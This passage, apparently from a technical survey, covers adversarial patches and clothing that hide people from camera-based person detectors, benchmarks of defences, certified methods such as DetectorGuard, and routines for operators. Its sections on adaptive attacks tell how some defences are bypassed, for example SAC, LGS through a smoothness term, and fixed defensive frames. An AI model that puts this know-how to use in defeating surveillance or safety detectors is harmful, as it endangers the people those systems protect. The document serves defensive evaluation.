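All three textures were almost completely effective against the undefended detector, so the limits did not weaken the attacks. Against the trained detector, the two limited textures did much less harm than the third. This comparison is approximate, because the first row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the other two from *Spectral Decomposition*, and the papers give different limits for the training perturbation. But it suggests that tests with AdvTexture and AdvCaT can make a trained detector look more robust than it is. PBCAT's AP of 60.2% and 56.4% was measured against those two attacks. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested PBCAT against a texture without such limits, which would be a valuable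 next test.

Attackers are trying to make patterns look natural without losing as much effectiveness against detectors. *AdvTiles* describes a camouflage made of small tiles, which lets the optimiser adjust local details and their arrangement while the overall pattern still looks like camouflage.

### Why defences overlook natural-looking patches

A natural-looking patch resembles something people normally wear, such as a picture of a dog on a T-shirt. To make one, an attacker can use an image generator and search its outputs for a picture that also lowers the detector's scores. Zheng and colleagues tested two such patches, both of dogs, one from a generative adversarial network and the other from a diffusion model.

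Both dog patches were much weaker than ordinary patches. Averaged over the detectors in the benchmark, AP for people was about 93% on clean images and 34% with the 2019 patch, but above 70% with either dog patch. A small gain from a defence may therefore only mean that there was little lost AP to recover. The table allows for this by showing in brackets the share of the lost AP that each defence recovered.

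| Patch | AP undefended | Gain with Ad-YOLO | Gain with NAPGuard | Gain with PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 33.9% | 23.5 points (40%) | 40.5 points (69%) | 34.5 points (59%) |
| Dog, adversarial network | 73.5% | 2.0 points (10%) | 7.8 points (40%) | 9.7 points (50%) |
| Dog, diffusion model | 71.2% | 0.9 points (4%) | 2.8 points (13%) | 13.4 points (62%) |

Even after this correction, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which learn from examples what patches look like, did much worse on the dogs. PAD, which needs no training on patches, recovered a similar share of the loss in all three cases.

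Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in ordinary and natural-looking patches and found little difference in the high range, which represents fine detail and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Earlier studies had attributed the difficulty to these high frequencies. Under that explanation, fine detail makes ordinary patches easier to spot than natural-looking ones, which blend in with their surroundings.

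They propose that the cause is the distribution of the patches, that is, which kinds of image they resemble. To measure this, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a neural network and compares the resulting features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary within each set. A low value means the network produces similar features for both sets. The distances were similar for patches from three ordinary attacks but differed for the natural-looking ones. A program trained mostly on ordinary patches would then be unlikely to recognise a patch that looks like a dog as an attack.

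One exception also fits this explanation. The AdvTexture patches made for YOLOv2 don't look natural, but they lay far from the other ordinary patches and also got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. Still, this is a correlation across five attack methods. A stronger test is to add natural patches to the training data and see whether the difficulty disappears.

Whether a patch looks natural matters less for a retrained person detector, because the detector only has to find the person, whatever the patch depicts. The evidence so far is encouraging but weak. *Spectral Decomposition* reports that an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with an added image filter reached an AP of 90% to 93% against five natural patches. But those patches already existed, so the test doesn't show how well a natural patch made to attack that detector would work.

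### Retraining on 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues tested whether more varied examples help by building the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset from 94 patches and retraining three defences on it: SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. In this benchmark, all three only find patches for a program to erase, so the results do not show how a person detector would change if it were trained on the same images.

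Retraining raised AP (overlap threshold 0.5) by an average of 15.09 points across the three defences and seven attack methods. The table shows AP before and after retraining, and separates the two attacks that the researchers kept out of the training data from the other five.

| Defence | Five methods in the training data | Two methods left out |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0% → 73.9% | 19.2% → 67.9% |
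| Ad-YOLO | 67.6% → 74.2% | 13.2% → 29.9% |
| NAPGuard | 76.2% → 85.6% | 51.2% → 72.0% |

The gain averaged 9.6 points for attack methods in the training data and 28.7 for those left out. The gain on the left-out methods is larger mainly because the original defences did so badly against them. It is also heavily influenced by one result, the rise in SAC's AP from 4.2% to 71.3% against the attack from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. Without that result, the overall average gain would be 12.5 points instead of 15.09.

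The natural patches are the stronger test of the distribution explanation. After retraining, NAPGuard's AP was between 85% and 86% against each of the five methods in the training data, including both dog patches, so it no longer had particular trouble with natural patches. However, the test images probably contained the same dogs as the training images, so NAPGuard may have learned to recognise those pictures rather than natural patches in general.

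The test on methods left out of training is fairer but narrow. It uses only three patches, two from *Making an Invisibility Cloak* and one from an attack designed for T-shirts, all made for YOLOv2 or YOLOv3. Of the 90 patches used for training, 88 came from five publications, some of which supplied several variants of one method. APDE includes patterns from AdvTexture only as patches, and contains no people dressed in them from head to foot.

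The supplement by Zheng and colleagues compares APDE with two smaller datasets. Retraining SAC on one of these, GAP, which has 25 types of patch, raised its AP against the *Invisibility Cloak* patches to 63.2% and achieved most of the gain that retraining on APDE did. Against the T-shirt patch, retraining on GAP raised SAC's AP from 34.3% to 45.1%, while retraining on APDE raised it to 64.5%. APDE has almost four times as many types of patch as GAP but also ten times as many images, so the comparison can't show whether the extra types or the extra images caused its larger gains.

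Training on more data can also make a defence worse. Retraining NAPGuard on *APRICOT* lowered its AP from 52.2% to 43.9% against the first attack and from 50.2% to 41.3% against the second. *APRICOT* contains only appearing attacks, so it may have trained NAPGuard to detect the wrong features.

All of these retraining tests used patches made for undefended detectors. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, but on the defences before retraining. The 15.09-point gain was therefore measured against old patches, including some from unfamiliar methods, and doesn't show how much of it would remain if an attacker targeted the retrained defence.

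### What more variety can cover

A program can easily vary a patch's size, shape, position, picture and folds. A defender who expects people to reuse published patterns has good reason to include all these variations in training. APDE suggests that some of the benefit extends to related attacks, though Ad-YOLO's 29.9% shows that this depends heavily on the model.

Training on square patches is less effective against adversarial clothing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on square patches alone left AP below 2% against both garment textures. None of the studies discussed here trained a person detector on images of people in adversarial clothing. The attacker's rendering program could produce such images. They might avoid the problem that makes very large patches bad training examples, because clothing leaves the person's outline visible.

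Rendered clothing would still become outdated as the detector's weights changed. In the filmed test, a texture optimised against the trained model raised the attack's success rate from 5.47% to 76.56% without a new kind of garment. A defender who adds clothing to the training images therefore has to test separately against kinds of attack that the training left out and new examples of the kinds it included.

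## Choosing other safeguards and maintaining the detector

Researchers have found new patches or garments that degrade each retrained detector discussed so far, so whoever approves a detector for use also has to decide which other safeguards to use with it. That decision depends on who might attack, how serious it would be to miss a person, and how many false alarms the staff can handle.

### Who might attack, and what a miss costs

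Retraining usually protects well against old patches, which are the threat to a shop that fears someone wearing a pattern copied from a published paper. A prison should expect an attacker to buy the same product and optimise a patch on a private copy. An operator who can't rule out such an attacker should assume that the attacker knows the weights and every added safeguard.

For a self-driving car, overlooking a pedestrian is more dangerous than reporting several people who aren't there. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, use this example to argue that a defence should recover missed people first and reduce false boxes second. A defence that only raises an alarm also needs someone to respond to it. A car can hand control back to its driver, as Xiang and Mittal (2021) point out in *DetectorGuard*,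 but an unattended gate has no one there to act on the alarm.

Each false alarm costs little, but together they can cost more than a safeguard saves. Suppose two people a year try to enter a site with a patch, each unnoticed entry costs 50,000 euros, and a safeguard raises the chance of noticing them from 40% to 80%. The safeguard then saves 2 × 0.4 × 50,000 = 40,000 euros a year. If each false alarm takes two euros' worth of a guard's time, the safeguard pays for itself only below 20,000 false alarms a year, or about 55 a day. A camera that checks one image per second checks 86,400 a day, so at most 0.06% of images may cause a separate false alarm. The alarm-raising safeguards described below raise false alarms on roughly 1% to 28% of ordinary images. Merging alarms from neighbouring images would help, since the same background often causes them repeatedly.

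### Covering the patch or limiting its effect

Many safeguards change the image before it reaches the detector. SAC uses a network to label each pixel as patch or not, then covers the patch. PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to find regions that don't fit their surroundings. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which have learned what ordinary images look like, to find regions that differ. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *DisPatch* replaces the patch with harmless content from a diffusion model, and *AntiStyler* (2026) tries to remove the patch's visual style.

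Other safeguards act on the features inside the detector. Feature norm clipping limits unusually large feature vectors, and Zmask looks for unusually strong responses. Yu and colleagues criticise feature norm clipping for depending too heavily on the chosen limit. If the limit is too high, the patch still works, and if it is too low, the detector may also miss people without a patch.

A defender can also train the masking program adversarially and leave the detector unchanged. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, put a small network in front of a trained YOLOv3. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the program multiplies the pixel's brightness by that number. During training, an attacker with access to both networks optimised a patch for ten steps, and the researchers then updated only the masking network. For comparison, they fine-tuned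 the detector itself against the same attack.

The table gives AP averaged over classes on COCO, with one 80-by-80-pixel patch placed at random in each image. The paper doesn't state an overlap threshold.

| Test images | Ordinary detector | Adversarially trained | With masking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 52.3 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| Noise patch | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Patch after 10 steps | 34.7 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
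| Patch after 20 steps | 29.1 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| Patch after 30 steps | 26.1 | 41.9 | 46.8 |

With the masking network, AP was only 1.7 points lower under the strongest patch than under the noise patch, compared with 7.5 points lower for the adversarially trained detector. This rare direct comparison between adversarial training and another safeguard favours the mask. But the attack was short, at 30 steps, and the adversarially trained detector was still losing AP as the number of steps grew. The scores also cover all 80 classes, and many of the patches probably lay on the background. A patch on someone's chest is harder to handle because masking it also removes part of the person.

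### Eleven defences in one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They ran nine of them on 11 detectors, and tested the other two, which come with proofs, on two detectors. The table shows the nine defences' AP for people at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The average covers all detectors and hiding attacks, and the worst case is the lowest AP for any one combination of detector and attack. Without a defence, the average AP was 30.74%.

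| Defence | Average AP | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% |
| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% |

The best three safeguards differ by less than a point on average but by up to 15 points in the worst case, and the worst case is the better guide for an operator who expects a capable attacker. The benefit also depends on the detector. YOLOv7's average AP under attack was 65.1% without any defence, but fell to 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender. An operator should therefore test a safeguard on the detector it will protect.

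Some candidates are too slow for live video. PAD, for example, takes about 30 seconds per image. SAC was the fastest of the nine, and NutNet was among the fastest.

How accurately a defence outlines the patch was a poor guide to how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard's outlines were the most accurate, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. An approver should ask for AP on people, even if a supplier advertises how well its product finds patches.

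All the figures in the table come from patches made for undefended detectors. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, with different results. SAC was easy to bypass, and an attacker could get past LGS by adding a smoothness term to the patch's training loss. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose diffusion model adds randomness that makes an effective patch harder to find. PAD, Jedi and Zmask remained relatively robust.

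PAD's result may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of optimising a patch through such a complex model, which is the problem of blocked gradients again. The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring, because they look for irregular detail and overactive features, and a patch that avoids these is less effective against the detector. However, both had low average AP to begin with, and the printed clothing of Zhang and colleagues still beat Jedi in most filmed frames. None of the nine combines a high average, resistance to adaptive attacks and a speed suitable for video.

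### Frames and decoys added to the image

The optimisation that makes an adversarial patch can also make a pattern that counteracts one. Yu and colleagues surround every image with a frame of optimised pixels. Their program alternates between adjusting a patch to hide people despite the frame and adjusting the frame to return the detector to the output it gave on the clean image. This resembles adversarial training, but the program changes the frame's pixels instead of the detector's weights.

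On INRIA images with the 2019 patch, the frame raised AP from 18.8% to 52.0% for YOLOv2 and from 49.2% to 69.3% for Faster R-CNN. Clean AP fell by less than one point. When patches were optimised on images that already had the frame, AP was 44.5% for YOLOv2 and 59.4% for Faster R-CNN. *Fight Fire with Fire* reports a harsher test on YOLOv8, in which 357 of 488 adaptive patches got past the frame. The studies used different detectors and measures, but in both, the frame stayed the same, so the attacker could optimise patches against it.

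*Fight Fire with Fire* therefore places small patterns inside the image and varies them at random. Even when a patch hides a person, the detector usually still produces a box for them, with a score too low to report. The program looks for boxes that score above about 0.05 and puts one of two patterns near them. The first, called a canary, is a picture of something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. The detector finds the canary in ordinary images but tends to miss it near an adversarial patch, so the program raises an alarm if it goes undetected. The second, called a woodpecker, strengthens the evidence for the hidden person, and the program raises an alarm if a person appears who wasn't in the original output.

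Canaries caused false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary images and woodpeckers on 1.4%. Using both took about a tenth of a second per image. The adaptive attack, which fitted each patch to a single image, gave these results:

| Defence on YOLOv8 | Patches that got past it, out of 488 |
|---|---|
| One canary, always on the left | 338 |
| One of three canaries, left or right at random | 0 |
| One woodpecker, always on the left | 228 |
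| One woodpecker, left or right at random | 0 |

The attacks on the two randomised versions took about 906 and 434 hours of computing. The zeros are impressive but show only that this search failed. If a patch had to beat every possible pattern to count as a success, there could still be patches that beat one of the two woodpeckers and so escape notice in about half of the images.

An attacker could also try to suppress the weak boxes, so that the program has nowhere to put its patterns. In a test on 40 images, this took patches covering 105% of the person's area on average, compared with 22% for ordinary hiding patches. The study considers patches this large impractical. Square ones would be, but adversarial clothing already covers much of the body, and the study didn't try this attack with a full outfit.

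### What DetectorGuard proves

A certified defence provides a proof for particular inputs, so a better search for patches can't overturn its result. The proof may cover detecting an attack or recovering from it. *MRCert* (2026) explains the difference for image classifiers. A defence that only detects attacks masks one part of the image at a time, at positions chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. It raises a warning if any mask changes the predicted label. A defence that recovers the label adds a second mask to each masked version whose label differs, and accepts the new label if it stays the same under every second mask.

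Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard detects patch attacks by running an ordinary detector alongside a second network, which estimates where objects are without drawing boxes. It raises an alarm if the second network finds a large cluster of evidence for an object and none of the ordinary detector's boxes overlap it. If the ordinary detector detects an object that the second network misses, DetectorGuard accepts the box, so the second network can miss many objects without lowering accuracy on clean images.

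The proof rests on how little of the image each feature in the second network depends on. Each feature covers a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can change only a few features. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each feature covers $r$ pixels and neighbouring features are $s$ pixels apart, the patch affects at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With $p=32$, $r=33$ and $s=8$, that is 8, or 64 of the 2,304 features in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. DetectorGuard also sets negative evidence to zero before adding it up. The most an attacker can do is to remove the evidence from those 64 features, because no feature can count against the presence of an object.

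To check one person in a test image, the program first confirms that DetectorGuard finds them without a patch. Then, for every allowed patch position, it sets all the evidence a patch there could affect to zero and checks whether a large enough cluster remains inside the person's box. If one remains for every position, the person is certified, meaning that no 32-by-32 patch at those positions can hide them without an alarm, whatever its pattern. The proof covers one patch per image.

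A person 120 pixels wide and 300 high covers about 480 features. A 32-pixel patch covers less than 3% of the person's box but can remove about 13% of the features. A 65-pixel patch, like those in many of the attacks on Faster R-CNN, can affect up to 169 features, or 35%. Certification therefore becomes much harder at the sizes attackers use.

The results below use YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. KITTI contains images from a car's camera. The certified shares cover all object classes, not only people, and come from 500 images per dataset.

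| Dataset | Clean AP, before and after | Images with a false alarm | Certified, patch far from object | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 92.9% → 92.4% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 73.6% → 73.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1% → 92.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 2.1% |

The last column applies to carried and worn patches. On COCO, DetectorGuard could guarantee detection or an alarm for fewer than one object in 50. The measure is strict, because an object with even one vulnerable position is not certified, and 44% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch. An uncertified person may still be hard to hide, but the operator has no proof either way.

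The guarantee is limited even for a certified person, because a box counts as a detection if it covers any part of them. In a crowd, a neighbour's box could therefore prevent an alarm even though the detector never reports the hidden person separately. The check also needs the clean image and the person's true box, so an approver can use it to measure what share of a test set is certified, but not to find out whether the person now in front of the camera is.

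ObjectSeeker tries to recover the object that a patch hides. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it masks the image in ways that remove the whole patch without knowing its shape, size or position, and an ordinary detector then finds the object in the masked image. The survey reports certified shares 10 to 40 percentage points above earlier work. However, ObjectSeeker also assumes a single patch, and *DisPatch* found that it did much worse on INRIA images, most of which contained several patches.

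Zheng and colleagues tested both certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on YOLOv3 with patches from one attack method. With one patch, AP for people was 32.2% undefended, 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. These are ordinary test scores and don't measure how many people were certified. *Fight Fire with Fire* reports false alarms on 15.5% of ordinary images for DetectorGuard and 28.2% for ObjectSeeker, which usually needed several seconds per image. DetectorGuard's false-alarm rate in these tests is far above its published one, perhaps because the rate rises with the ordinary detector's confidence threshold. An operator should measure the rate at the threshold the camera will use.

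### Safeguards outside the detector

A tracking program links a person's boxes from frame to frame. If the detector finds someone at the door and then loses them in the middle of an empty room, the program can keep their last position and raise an alarm. This helps against a patch that works only at some angles or distances, but not if the detector misses the person from the start, because the program then has no track to continue.

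PercepGuard, a defence, tracks objects and checks whether each one moves in a way that fits its reported class. *Fight Fire with Fire* tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector report cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.781, compared with 0.834 for canaries and woodpeckers together. This is evidence that movement can expose a wrong label, but it doesn't apply to people the detector misses altogether, because PercepGuard needs a box to follow. Xiang and Mittal expect information from several frames to make detection more robust, but left this for future work.

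A second sensor can be added to the colour camera as protection against patches. A thermal camera records heat and a laser scanner records shape, so there is no particular reason to expect a printed pattern optimised for a colour camera to fool either. But an attacker who knows about the second sensor can attack that too. *Fight Fire with Fire* mentions physical objects designed to hide other objects from 3D detectors. If the system reports a person only when both sensors detect one, a patch that fools the camera is enough to hide the person. Reporting a person when either sensor detects one means the attacker has to fool both, but the system then raises false alarms from both sensors.

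Staff can check alarms and search footage for people the detector missed, but they have limited time for both. If they review a random 1% of footage in one-minute clips, a single one-minute intrusion has about a 1% chance of being sampled. Someone who makes 50 such intrusions has a $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%, chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Random review can therefore help discover a repeated attack, but it is a poor way to stop the first one.

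Images from confirmed attacks are useful for the next retraining. A person should draw the true boxes, as for any other training image. The defender can then cut out the patch and paste it onto other people, and keep some of the original photographs for testing only. The defender should not add suspicious images to the training data automatically, because an attacker controls part of what the camera records.

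Images from the site may also improve the added safeguards. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, canaries and woodpeckers made from 20 images of each indoor or outdoor scene raised no false alarms in tests on those scenes. This is encouraging for a fixed camera, but moving the camera or a new season could change the result.

### A routine for each release

Retraining makes sense when staff confirm an attack, when a newly published patch lowers recall below the promised level, or when the cameras or surroundings change. Retraining on a fixed schedule without new patches or images takes computing time and testing, and may improve the detector little.

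Each retraining can also weaken the other safeguards. The masking network of Chiang and colleagues, the frame of Yu and colleagues and the canaries are all fitted to one detector's weights. After a retraining, the defender should at least test them again and may have to remake them. DetectorGuard's second network doesn't depend on the ordinary detector, but retraining that detector can still change how often DetectorGuard raises false alarms.

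A release could then go through these steps:

1. Run the new version on clean images from the site and count missed people and false alarms.
2. Run it on a regression set, a fixed collection of test images with old patches that every version must pass.
3. Optimise new patches against the complete system, including every added safeguard, using the attack test described earlier.
4. Have someone who didn't train the detector compare the results with limits set in advance.
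5. Store the version, the patches and the results, and move the strongest new patches into the next regression set.

The regression set guards against the forgetting that Bayer and colleagues observed when they trained only on the latest patches. Its results should be reported separately for each patch, because an average over 50 patches hardly changes when one of them starts to fool the detector again. The limits on how far recall may fall must also allow for chance. With 500 people per patch and a recall of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points for one version and 2.5 points for the difference between two, if the tests are independent. A limit of one point would often block a harmless update, but a fall of more than five points deserves an explanation.

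The operator can then make the kind of specific claim that Athalye and colleagues ask for, such as, "In 15 white-box attacks on version 4, using one flat square patch covering up to 10% of a person's bounding box, the system found at least 70% of people at a confidence threshold of 0.4. We did not test adversarial clothing or several patches at once." The claim no longer applies once the weights, thresholds or safeguards change.

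Official guidance defines terms for such claims but sets no passing score. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats a hiding patch as an evasion attack, which changes the input to a trained model. NIST lists adversarial training among the mitigations but warns that it reduces accuracy and requires more computing.

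Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems. It requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Whether a person detector counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A detector used as a safety component in road traffic management would normally qualify, while one that only counts visitors in a shop would not. The starting date differs between categories of high-risk system, so providers need to check the current date for theirs.
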